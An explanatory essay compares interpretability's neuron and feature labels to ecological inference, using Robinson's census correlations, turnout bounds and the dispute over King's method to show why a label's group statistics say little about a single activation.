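# What a neuron's label tells you about a single activation

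## What is a neuron's label, and how is it made?

A neuron's label is a short description of what one unit inside a neural network responds to, such as "cat faces" or "text in Arabic script". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, make these labels by collecting many inputs on which the unit was active and describing what those inputs have in common. People then apply the labels to inputs outside that collection. For example, someone who sees that the unit labelled "poisons" was active at one word in a conversation might conclude that the conversation touches on poisons there. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on what can be inferred about one member of a large collection from figures for the whole. Statisticians study this kind of question as ecological inference, the estimation of facts about individuals from figures for groups.

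### Neurons and polysemanticity

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a long list of numbers that the network computes from the list before it. A neuron is one entry in a list between the input and the output. The network computes it by multiplying the numbers in the previous layer by fixed weights, adding up the products and, in a common design, replacing a negative total with zero. The result on a given input is the neuron's activation. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each neuron has one activation at every token. A neuron "fires" when its activation exceeds some threshold, so any count of firings depends on the threshold.

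Training sets a network's weights, and nobody chooses what each neuron will respond to, but some neurons turn out to have an obvious role. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dog heads. They also describe a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. When researchers adjust an image step by step to increase this neuron's activation, they get cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but no blend of them. This is evidence against the neuron responding to a feature that cats and cars share, such as a resemblance between eyes and headlamps.

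A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. A dog-head neuron in the same network responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, but it isn't polysemantic, because both are dog heads. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, which are the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page.

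The usual explanation for why training would produce such a neuron is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across many neurons. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car neuron, and the information about cars is instead spread across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. This works because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can recover which of them is present from the whole pattern, but not from the activation of one neuron in it.

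A neuron can also come to have several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise divide its prediction among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always divides its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though superposition is impossible with only one neuron.

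### Learned features

If the pattern carries the meaning, one remedy is to label patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write **x** for the list of all activations in a layer at one token. The autoencoder approximates it as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a fixed direction (a pattern across neurons) and each f is a number, zero or positive, that gives how much of that pattern is present. Training penalises the error of the approximation and also the total size of the f's, so that only a few of them differ from zero at any token. Each f is a learned feature. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion such lists from a layer of 512 neurons, and the run they studied most closely had 4,096 learned features, among them one for DNA sequences and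 one for Hebrew.

Researchers no longer agree that neurons need replacing in this way. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. The choice makes little difference for labelling, because neurons and learned features both output one number per token and both have to be described in words.

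### The labelling procedure

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to inspect one at a time. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to inspect them instead. Later methods build on this one, though both models are now old. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out the steps in *Automated Interpretability*.

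The researchers first ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 passages and recorded the neuron's activation at every token. They kept the 20 passages on which it was highest and gave these, with the activations marked, to GPT-4, which proposed a short description of what the neuron fires on. That description is the label. To test it they used GPT-4 again, this time as a "simulator". The simulator received the label and some passages without their activations, and predicted from the label alone how active the neuron would be at each token. The label score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. With aᵢ for the real activation at token i, sᵢ for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages,

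score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²].

The correlation equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and is near 0 when there is no linear relation between them. Bills and colleagues also used a more thorough test, replacing the real activations in the network with the simulated ones and measuring how much its output changed. This test took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

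Most labels scored badly. OpenAI's summary of the same name reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which it says means that the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. The label may not account for the neuron's weaker activations. A typical neuron fires so rarely that a handful of random passages may contain no firing at all, so the researchers scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. The mixture was five of each, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023).

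Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can score well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong, but scoring reveals the error only if a scored passage contains "2001". The top passages usually won't, because they are selected by the neuron's own firings. If one passage in a thousand in the corpus contains "2001", the chance that any of five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about half of one percent, so the label gets a perfect score nearly every time.

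Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found the same weakness by experiment in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took neurons with a known best concept, added random inputs to the concept until it covered twice as many, and checked whether the score dropped, as it should when a concept is too broad. The score dropped for 99.9% of neurons when they used correlation over evenly sampled inputs, but for only 60% when they used correlation over a mixture of top and random inputs.

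The same method works for learned features with small changes. Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write the labels and simulate the activations. They drew half of the scored passages from across the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one examines only the top passages. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found a related trade-off in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Labels written from the top passages alone were concise but missed the weaker activations, while labels written from the whole range were sometimes too broad to mean much.

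Paulo and colleagues also introduced a cheaper test, detection scoring, in which a language model reads the label and a set of whole passages and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. They put the cost at about $590 per 100,000 features, against $3,600 for the cheaper of two ways to run a simulation with the same model. Detection scoring is now common; *Group-SAE* (2024) and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) both use it. It is an improvement in that it tests passages where the feature is silent, but the proportions are still artificial. In their comparison of labelling methods, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 passages where it fires and 100 where it does not, whereas by their own estimate a feature fires in fewer than one in 10,000 of the relevant passages. We therefore can't infer from a good detection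 score how often the label is true when the unit fires.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron has the label "poisons". Someone runs the network on 1,000,000 tokens of text, sets the activation level that counts as firing, and has careful readers mark every token where the text is about poisons. The neuron fires on 1,000 tokens and the readers mark 800, with 600 tokens in both groups.

| | Poisons present | Poisons absent | Total |
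|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Neuron silent | 200 | 998,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 800 | 999,200 | 1,000,000 |

The **hit rate** is how often the neuron fires when the concept is present (600 of 800 tokens, or 75%). The **false-alarm rate** is how often it fires when the concept is absent (400 of 999,200 tokens, or about 0.04%). The **precision** is how often the concept is present when the neuron fires (600 of 1,000 tokens, or 60%).

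A false-alarm rate of 0.04% sounds like near perfection. The neuron stays silent on all but one in 2,500 of the tokens that have nothing to do with poisons. And yet 40% of its firings are wrong. The two percentages count the same 400 tokens, and only the denominator differs. Tokens without poisons outnumber tokens with them by about 1,250 to one, so even a tiny fraction of the larger group is a crowd next to the 600 correct firings. What drives this is the base rate, the share of all tokens at which the concept is present, here 0.08%. With h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate,

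precision = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)],

and when b is very small the second term in the denominator can rival the first, however good f looks by itself.

Real units show the pattern too. One learned feature that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That is an enormous concentration, and it still leaves about one firing in five on something else. The figure also moves with the threshold. Among the feature's weakest activations 25% of tokens are Arabic, and among activations above 5, on the feature's own scale, 98% are. (How labels fare in wider tests is a separate matter, and the Arabic feature is one that its discoverers picked because it was easy to check.)

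Huang et al. and Oikarinen et al. use "precision" and "recall" the opposite way from this report, because they treat the label as a prediction and the firing as the fact it predicts. Their "precision" is the hit rate defined above, and their "recall" is what this report calls precision.

Over the full million tokens, the "poisons" neuron's label would score 0.67, which is the correlation between firing and the presence of poisons when each is counted as 1 or 0. A score based on five top passages and five random ones would probably miss the neuron's 400 mistaken firings. Suppose the strongest firings are all on poisons and each random passage is 50 tokens long. The random passages then contain 250 tokens in total, and if the mistaken firings are scattered evenly through the text, there is only about a 10% chance that these passages include any of them.

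### Two claims

"This neuron usually responds to poisons" is a claim about the million tokens. It can mean that the neuron usually fires when poisons are present (75% in the table) or that poisons are usually present when the neuron fires (60%), and the table supports both readings.

"This firing is about poisons" is a claim about one token. The table shows that readers found poisons present in 600 of the neuron's 1,000 firings, but not whether this firing is one of them. Even if it is, the readers marked only that poisons were present, and a neuron can fire at such a token because of something else in the sentence. Suppose the neuron fires equally strongly on "arsenic" in a report of a murder trial and on "Viper" in a review of a sports car. Both firings carry the label "poisons" and come from a neuron with a precision of 60%, but only the firing on "arsenic" has anything to do with poison.

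## Why can group figures be right and the conclusion about an individual wrong?

The "poisons" table has numbers in all four inner cells only because careful readers marked every token. Analysts in other fields often have only the totals along the table's edges, which statisticians call margins. An election office knows how many people in a district voted, and the census office knows how many residents belong to a minority, but nobody has counted the minority voters. To learn about individuals, analysts then have to estimate the inner cells from the margins. This is called ecological inference, where "ecological" refers to the environment people live in, and so to figures for places. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) mentions economists who have sales by region but not by shopper, and health researchers who get outcomes only by census area because finer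 figures would compromise privacy.

### Robinson's census study

W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the standard warning against careless ecological inference. Sociologists of the time wanted to know how individuals behave but had figures only for areas, so they used correlations between the area figures instead, usually without saying so. Robinson chose two questions for which the 1930 US census also gave the number of people with each combination of traits, so he could compare the correlation across areas with the correlation across individuals.

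One question was whether immigrants were more likely to be illiterate. The census counts, in thousands of people aged ten or over, were these:

| | Foreign-born | Native-born | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 1,304 | 2,614 | 3,918 |
| Literate | 11,913 | 81,441 | 93,354 |
| Total | 13,217 | 84,055 | 97,272 |

About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. If each trait counts as 1 or 0, the correlation across individuals is 0.118, which is positive but weak because most people in both groups could read. Robinson then set aside the individual data and correlated the percentage of foreign-born residents in each area with the percentage of illiterate residents. This correlation was negative, meaning that areas with a higher share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. A researcher with only the area figures would have concluded that immigrants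 were more literate than the native-born.

His other question was about race, and here the sign stayed the same but the size did not:

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

A correlation of 0.946 looks like near-identity between the two traits. In fact 84% of black residents could read.

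In 2011 te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported that one of these area figures was wrong because Robinson had used the wrong state-level data for the foreign-born. The correct correlation across states is about −0.46, which still has the opposite sign from the one for individuals, so inferring the individual correlation from it would still be a mistake.

### Why the sign flipped

Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was already more literate. *forgnlit30*, a data set in a statistics package, lists 1930 figures for each state's white population, and R-bloggers' *Open data and ecological fallacy* includes some of its rows. In New Mexico, 3% of white residents were foreign-born, and 7.7% of native-born white residents were illiterate. In Washington State, 19% of white residents were foreign-born, and the illiteracy rate was 0.3% among those born in the US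 and 2.9% among those born abroad.

So an immigrant in Washington was roughly ten times as likely to be illiterate as a native-born neighbour. But the state's overall rate was 0.19 × 2.9% + 0.81 × 0.3%, or about 0.8%, while New Mexico's was above 7%. The state with more immigrants did have far less illiteracy, but the immigrants were not the reason for it.

Robinson gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Write r for the correlation across individuals, rₑ for the correlation across areas and r_w for the average correlation among people who live in the same area. Rearranged, his equation is

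r = η₁η₂ · rₑ + √(1 − η₁²) · √(1 − η₂²) · r_w,

where η₁ and η₂ measure how strongly each trait clusters by area. An η is 0 if every area has the same percentage of people with the trait, and 1 if in every area either everyone has it or no one does. For the foreign-born, r is positive and rₑ negative, so r_w has to be positive, and large enough to outweigh the first term. Within their own divisions, that is, immigrants were on the whole more often illiterate than natives.

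The equation also explains how the correlation could be 0.946 for areas but only 0.203 for individuals. Percentages for areas leave out the variation among people in the same area, which is most of the variation in a trait like literacy. If r_w was not negative, the weight on the area correlation was at most 0.203/0.946, or about 0.21. The two correlations can even be unrelated. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a county-level study of infant mortality, constructs a small dataset in which the group averages correlate at 0.998 and the individual values at −0.072.

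Such a reversal can also happen without settlement, when a place changes how the people in it behave. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in regions with a higher percentage of black residents, although surveys found that black voters were less likely to support him. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, quoted in a Harvard Medical School article on Robinson's legacy, infers that other voters must have been more likely to choose Wallace when they lived in districts with many black residents.

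That article reports on a reanalysis of Robinson's data, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues' *Revisiting Robinson* (2009), which argues that researchers had learned the lesson too well and come to ignore places altogether. Subramanian and colleagues fitted a model with terms for each person's race and nativity and also for the state. The racial and national make-up of the states did not account for the differences in illiteracy between them. Once the model allowed for those differences, the links between illiteracy and a person's race or nativity became considerably weaker. Jim Crow laws, which segregated schools by race, had a strong effect on illiteracy, most of all among black residents. The paper calls the neglect of such conditions the "individualistic fallacy". (Subramanian had no quarrel with Robinson's arithmetic at the time and called it "flawless", two years before co-writing the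 correction.)

Robinson's tables support the point about places. In the Middle Atlantic division, 3.7% of black residents and 3.5% of white residents were illiterate. He printed tables for four of the nine divisions, and subtracting those four from the national totals gives an illiteracy rate of 19% for black residents of the other five, which include the whole South. The national rate for black residents was 16%. That figure is correct and comes from counting individuals, but it was more than four times too high for a black resident of the Middle Atlantic division.

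### One equation, two unknowns

Correlations compress a table into one number, so perhaps a more careful use of the margins would do better. The way to find out is to write down everything that the margins of a single area imply. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, does this for a voting precinct. Let X be the share of voting-age residents who belong to some group and T the share of all voting-age residents who voted. Both are public. What the analyst wants is b, the share of group members who voted, and w, the share of everyone else who voted. The four quantities satisfy

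T = bX + w(1 − X).

This equation holds by definition, but it has two unknowns, b and w. In general, infinitely many pairs of values satisfy it, so the data do not identify b.

They do rule out some values, as Duncan and Davis pointed out in 1953. Solving the equation for w gives w = (T − bX)/(1 − X). Since w is a share, it can't be negative, which requires bX ≤ T and so b ≤ T/X. Nor can it exceed 1, which requires T − bX ≤ 1 − X and so b ≥ (T − (1 − X))/X. And b is a share as well. Together,

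max(0, (T − (1 − X))/X) ≤ b ≤ min(1, T/X).

The lower bound describes the case where as many outsiders as possible voted and the group cast only the votes left over. The upper bound describes the case where the group cast as many of the votes as possible.

Suppose two precincts each have 1,000 voting-age residents. In the first, 800 residents belong to the group and 620 people voted. The group's turnout was between 52.5% (420 of 800, if all 200 outsiders voted) and 77.5% (620 of 800, if no outsiders voted). In the second, only 200 residents belong to the group and 380 people voted. The group's turnout there could be anywhere from 0%, if outsiders cast all 380 votes, to 100%, if all 200 members voted and outsiders cast the other 180.

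| | X | T | Range for b | Range for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% precinct | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.525 to 0.775 | 0 to 1 |
| 20% precinct | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0 to 1 | 0.225 to 0.475 |

Turnout is higher where the group is larger, but members may or may not vote more than other people. If 70% of members and 30% of outsiders voted in both precincts, turnout would be exactly 0.62 in the 80% precinct and 0.38 in the 20% precinct. Turnout would be the same if 55% of members and 90% of outsiders voted in the 80% precinct, and 30% of members and 40% of outsiders voted in the 20% precinct. In this second case, members vote less than their neighbours in both places. To pick one of these answers, an estimator has to add an assumption, for example that each group votes at the same rate everywhere.

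### Which groups are informative

In the 80% precinct, overall turnout narrows the range of b, the members' turnout rate, but not of w, the outsiders' rate. Members outnumber outsiders four to one there, so raising b by one percentage point means lowering w by four to keep overall turnout the same. As b rises from 0.525 to 0.775, w falls from 1 to 0, so b must lie in that range. In the 20% precinct, overall turnout narrows the range of w but not of b. Raising b by one point there lowers w by only a quarter of a point, so b can take any value from 0 to 1 without w getting near either limit.

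When both bounds lie strictly between 0 and 1, as in the 80% precinct, the distance between them is (1 − X)/X. This is 0.25 for X = 0.8 and falls to zero at X = 1, where every voter is a member of the group and b equals T. King gives a real example from 1990, a Pennsylvania precinct where 88% of the voting-age population was Hispanic and turnout was 19%. The bounds on Hispanic turnout there are only about 14 percentage points apart, while turnout among the other residents could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The margins don't narrow the range of b at all when T is at least X and at most 1 − X, because the group is then small enough that the total is consistent with all of its members voting or none of them voting.

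How useful group totals are depends on which group the question is about. Duncan and Davis used figures for working women in Chicago in 1940, which Cho and Manski (2008) reproduce in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*. Of 409,853 employed women, 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. From these totals alone, the share of nonwhite women in domestic service could be anything from 0 to 100%. But even if all of them were domestic servants, the other 6,073 servants must have been white, so the share for white women was between 1.6% and 8.8%.

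### Why more precincts don't help

Adding precincts doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds one equation and two unknowns, its own b and its own w. Cho and Manski class this as a problem of identification, not statistical inference, since it comes from the kind of data rather than the amount. A pollster can reduce sampling error by interviewing more people, but a precinct's turnout has no sampling error to reduce, because the election office has already counted everybody.

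A thousand copies of the 20% precinct would thus leave b anywhere from 0 to 1. Adding the 80% precinct narrows the range. Of the 1,000 members in the two precincts, at least 420 + 0 and at most 620 + 200 voted, so their overall turnout is between 0.42 and 0.82. Nearly all of that information comes from the 80% precinct and describes the members who live there. If members in mostly-member areas vote differently from members elsewhere, their turnout is a poor guide to the turnout of the 200 members in the other precinct.

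### Redrawing the boundaries

Suppose the election office merges the two precincts. The new one has 2,000 residents, half of them members, and 1,000 votes, so X and T are both 0.5. The residents and their votes are the same, but b can again be anything from 0 to 1, instead of only 0.42 to 0.82. If the office had instead put all the members in one precinct and all the outsiders in the other, the two precincts' turnouts would have been the exact turnouts of the two groups. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, meaning that results depend on the size of the areas and where their boundaries run. Cho and Manski treat it as another form of the ecological inference problem. Robinson's correlations, for example, are all further from zero for the nine divisions than for the states that make them up. Gehlke and Biehl had noticed in 1934 that correlations tend to grow with the size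 of the areas. Robinson attributed this to larger areas being more mixed inside, so that traits cluster less by area and both η's fall, which raises the area correlation. The correlation inside each area also rises, which lowers the area correlation, but he found this effect to be weaker.

### From a rate to a person

Even with the most convenient boundaries, we could have learned only a rate. If that rate, b, is exactly 0.7, a member drawn at random has a 0.7 probability of having voted. But people usually ask about a particular member and know something more about her, such as that she is 19 or moved to the area last month. Turnout among members like her may be far from 0.7, just as black illiteracy in the Middle Atlantic division was far from the national rate. We can tell what every member did from b only if it is 1, meaning they all voted, or 0, meaning none did.

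## What assumptions turn group figures into individual estimates, and when have they failed?

In the two-precinct example, the totals are consistent with any overall turnout among members between 42% and 82%. A judge or historian usually wants a single figure, and statisticians have several methods for estimating one. Each method adds an assumption about how behaviour varies from place to place. The assumption was wrong in many of the cases where researchers could check the estimates against individual records.

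### Goodman's regression

Leo Goodman described the simplest method in 1953. It assumes that members vote at the same rate in every precinct and that outsiders do too, so b and w are two fixed numbers instead of a new pair for each precinct. The identity T = bX + w(1 − X) then describes a straight line:

T = w + (b − w)X.

The analyst plots each precinct's turnout against its share of members, X, and fits a line through the points. The line's height estimates w at X = 0, where everyone is an outsider, and b at X = 1, where everyone is a member. In the example, turnout rises from 0.38 to 0.62 as X goes from 0.2 to 0.8, a slope of 0.4. Extending the line to both ends gives estimated turnout of 30% for outsiders and 70% for members.

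Cho and Manski quote Goodman's warning that regression on area figures can't in general replace the study of individuals, though it may help "in very special circumstances". It can help only when the rates are constant.

### The neighbourhood model

Under the Voting Rights Act, plaintiffs who want a court to redraw district lines have to show that a minority votes cohesively and that the majority usually outvotes it. Ballots are secret, so the plaintiffs' experts in a suit against Los Angeles County used Goodman's regression. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*, attacked it with a rival assumption, the neighbourhood model: within a precinct, the two groups vote alike. The groups can still differ overall, because they live in different places. (The critics had a side in the case, as consultants to the county's lawyers.)

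In the example, this model assigns members a turnout of 62% in the precinct where 800 of them live and 38% in the precinct where 200 live. That is 496 + 76 = 572 voters out of 1,000 members, or about 57%. For outsiders, the total is 124 + 304 = 428 out of 1,000, or about 43%.

One assumption gives a gap of 40 points and the other a gap of 14, but both reproduce the turnout of both precincts exactly, so we can't use fit to choose between them. A hundred more precincts on the same line wouldn't help, because both models would fit those exactly too.

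In Los Angeles, the conclusion depended on the choice of model. For Torres, a Hispanic candidate in a 1982 congressional primary, regression estimated support at 88% among Hispanic voters and 27% among others, which would mean a polarised electorate. The neighbourhood model estimated 57% and 47%. For another candidate, Reza, regression put Hispanic support at an impossible 231%, a figure Freedman and colleagues confirmed was not a typographical error.

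The neighbourhood model's estimates depend on how precinct boundaries are drawn. If the election office merges the example's two precincts, the model estimates 50% for both groups, although nobody's vote has changed. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* points out that if the model's assumption holds for precincts, it can't in general also hold for counties.

### Aggregation bias

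Goodman's regression can still work when the rates vary somewhat, but only if the variation is unrelated to X, according to McCartan and Kuriwaki's *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025). If members vote more in some precincts because of a local contest, and their share of those precincts is no larger than elsewhere, the differences cancel out over many precincts. They don't cancel out if members vote more wherever their share is larger. The resulting error is called aggregation bias, and it occurs when the individual relation varies with the groups' make-up.

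A little algebra shows why it is so hard to see. Suppose both groups' rates drift upwards with the share of members, so that b = b₀ + kX and w = w₀ + kX. Substituting these into the identity gives

T = w₀ + (b₀ − w₀ + k)X.

The precincts still lie on a straight line, but its slope is now the gap between the groups plus the drift, so the regression estimate of the gap includes the drift. In the example, a slope of 0.4 fits equally well with a 40-point gap and no drift (Goodman's method), a 40-point drift and no gap (the neighbourhood model), or a gap and a drift of 20 points each.

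If the two groups drift by different amounts, the points lie on a curve, which a test may detect, but there is no curve if the groups drift together. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) argues that regression can test for aggregation bias and test the neighbourhood model if the analyst treats the rates as random quantities, and that most applications don't use this ability. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a test based on departures from linearity, but describe it as approximate and limited in power.

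### King's method

Gary King's method of 1997 combines the bounds with a distribution of rates across precincts. If b and w are plotted along two sides of a square, each running from 0 to 1, a precinct's totals confine its true pair of rates to a straight line across the square. King lets the pairs differ between precincts but assumes that they all come from one distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve cut off at the edges of the square.

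The method first estimates the curve's five parameters (two centres, two spreads and a correlation) from all the precincts together. Then, for each precinct, it averages the points on the precinct's line, weighting each point by its probability under the curve. The whole line lies inside the square, so the estimate always stays within the precinct's bounds and can't be a figure like 231%. The overall figure is the average of the precinct estimates, weighted by the number of members in each precinct.

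In the example, the two lines cross at b = 0.7 and w = 0.3, which is Goodman's answer. Two precincts are too few to estimate five parameters, but if many lines passed close to that point, King's method would put the centre of the curve near it. The curve is the same for every precinct whatever its share of members, so King's model doesn't allow for drift either. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* concludes that both methods rely on the same strong assumption to identify their answers. King's method is often more precise when the assumption holds, and it also gives an estimate for each precinct.

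### Tests against known truth

Researchers test these methods on data in which they know each individual's answer. They add the answers up into precinct totals, then check whether a method can recover the individual answers from those totals.

Freedman and colleagues compared such estimates with the true figures for party registration in Los Angeles. Democrats made up 66.8% of Hispanic registrants and 53.5% of the others, a gap of 13 points. Regression overestimated the gap at 30 points (80.5% and 50.1%), and the neighbourhood model underestimated it at 6.5 points (61.0% and 54.5%). The cause was that the Democratic share in both groups rose with the proportion of Hispanics in the precinct. Among Hispanic registrants, the fitted trend rose from 54% in precincts with hardly any Hispanics to 90% in precincts where nearly everyone was Hispanic.

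The same thing happens with current data. North Carolina's voter file lists race and party for 5.1 million registrants in 2,465 precincts. Among them, 73.8% of black registrants and 19.5% of white registrants are Democrats, a gap of 54 points. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* reports that King's method, applied to the precinct totals, estimated a gap of 72 points. Its estimate was 12 points too high for black registrants and 6 points too low for white registrants. Black registrants are more often Democrats in precincts where they are more concentrated, and those precincts influence the estimate most.

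The same work tested how well the methods recover ticket splitting, or voting for one party's candidate for president and the other's for the House. It checked their estimates against anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts in 2020. In part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican House candidate. Goodman's line gave 9%, and implied that 102% of Trump voters chose him. Across the 63 districts, the methods tended to underestimate ticket splitting. Each presidential candidate's voters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone voted for that candidate, so the precincts that look most informative were the least typical.

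In these tests, regression mostly exaggerated a real difference, but it can also get the direction wrong. A regression across North Carolina's counties would suggest that black voters favoured George Wallace more than other voters did in 1968. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of black respondents who had voted said they had voted for him.

### The dispute over King's method

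King presented his method as a solution, in the title of his book, and the claim drew a sharp response. Cho (1998), in *Iff the Assumption Fits*, compared it with Goodman's regression on one invented data set and two real ones. These are the percentages for each pair of groups:

| Quantity | Truth | Goodman | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton vote, minority / majority (invented) | 62 / 43 | 90 / 20 | 77 / 30 |
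| College graduates, black / white | 53 / 51 | 23 / 60 | 34 / 57 |
| Support for Thomas Hsieh, Chinese / non-Chinese | 88 / 63 | 91 / 49 | 86 / 61 |

In the invented data, minority voters support Clinton at a rate of 70% in three precincts that lean Democratic and 50% in three that lean Republican. More of them live in the Democratic precincts, so their rate rises with their share of the population. King's method does better than regression here but still more than doubles the gap. (The neighbourhood model would give 54% and 49%, which is too small a gap.)

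The college figures come from a survey of 1,646 Californians, grouped into 30 precincts. The two groups had almost the same share of graduates, but both methods estimated a much lower share for black respondents, though King's method gave that estimate a standard error of 40 points. Cho was more troubled by the diagnostics, a set of plots that King provides to warn users when the assumptions fail. The plots gave no clear warning, and the basic model was acceptable by King's checklist. In the third data set, on a candidate for San Francisco's city council, King's estimates were good. Without the individual answers, a user could not have told which of the two real data sets had the good estimates.

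Freedman, Klein, Ostland and Roberts (1998), in *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem*, reached a similar verdict from their own test data. They found that King's results were far from the truth and close to those of ordinary regression, that his diagnostics were unreliable, and that the neighbourhood model was more accurate. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that they had misunderstood his approach and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data. According to McCue (1999), in *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method*, the critics answered that King had refused first. King used simulations to argue that the critics had misapplied his diagnostics, and they produced evidence that they hadn't. McCue, who was critical of King's statistics, observed that the neighbourhood model is more a rule for dividing up votes than a statistical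 model.

King's best argument was that if a precinct's bounds are narrow, an estimate that respects them can't be far off, however severe the aggregation bias. He used it again in *Isolating Spatial Autocorrelation, Aggregation Bias, and Distributional Violations in Ecological Inference* (2002) to argue that simulations by Anselin and Cho were invalid because they left the bounds out. The argument is correct, but it applies only to estimates with narrow bounds. Cho had also repeated a simulation that King called a worst case, with strong aggregation bias and uninformative bounds. Over 250 simulated data sets, King's estimates for one group were on average 25 standard errors from the truth, compared with 19 for regression.

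The dispute over who withheld data doesn't affect those simulations or the later results from North Carolina. Both support the critics' main point that King's method doesn't remove aggregation bias. They don't show that the neighbourhood model is better in general. Freedman and colleagues had already conceded that each of the two older methods failed in some of the Los Angeles contests where they could check.

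The error margins on such estimates can still be accurate. *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008) constructs 95% intervals for split-ticket voting in New Zealand's 1996 election, and they contained the true percentage in 95.5% of districts.

### Comparing like with like

In Cho's invented data, an analyst who knew which precincts leaned Democratic could fit one line to those and another to the rest, and would recover all the rates exactly. This suggests a weaker assumption. Let Z stand for what the analyst knows about a precinct, such as income and population density, and N for its number of residents. McCartan and Kuriwaki assume

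E[b, w | Z, X, N] = E[b, w | Z].

Among precincts with the same Z, the average rates do not vary with the share of members or the size of the precinct.

They tested this on 1,759 precincts around Miami by estimating what percentage of registrants in each racial group were Republicans. Regression without background information gave estimates that were 9 points too high for both white and Hispanic registrants, and negative percentages for black and Asian registrants. One reason is that many Hispanic residents of Miami are Cuban American. In census tracts where Cubans were the majority of Hispanic voters, 40% of Hispanic registrants were Republicans, against 24% elsewhere. With 16 background variables and indicators for location, the error fell to 2 points for white registrants and 0.4 for Hispanic registrants.

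That is a great improvement, but only in the estimate for the whole metropolitan area. The typical error for Hispanic registrants in a single precinct was still 9.7 points. More precincts would bring the overall estimate closer to the truth, but some error for single precincts would always remain.

It is hard to know which variables belong in Z. For the California survey, Cho tried income and age, both related to education. With income, King's method estimated that 51% of black and 54% of white respondents were graduates, close to the truth. With age, it estimated 17% and 62%. Even a well-chosen variable may not help. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* considers adjusting the Wallace vote for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Among counties where that share was similar, white support for Wallace may well be unrelated to the number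 of black voters. But the 1860 share predicts the black share of the population so closely that adjusting for it leaves too little variation for a useful estimate.

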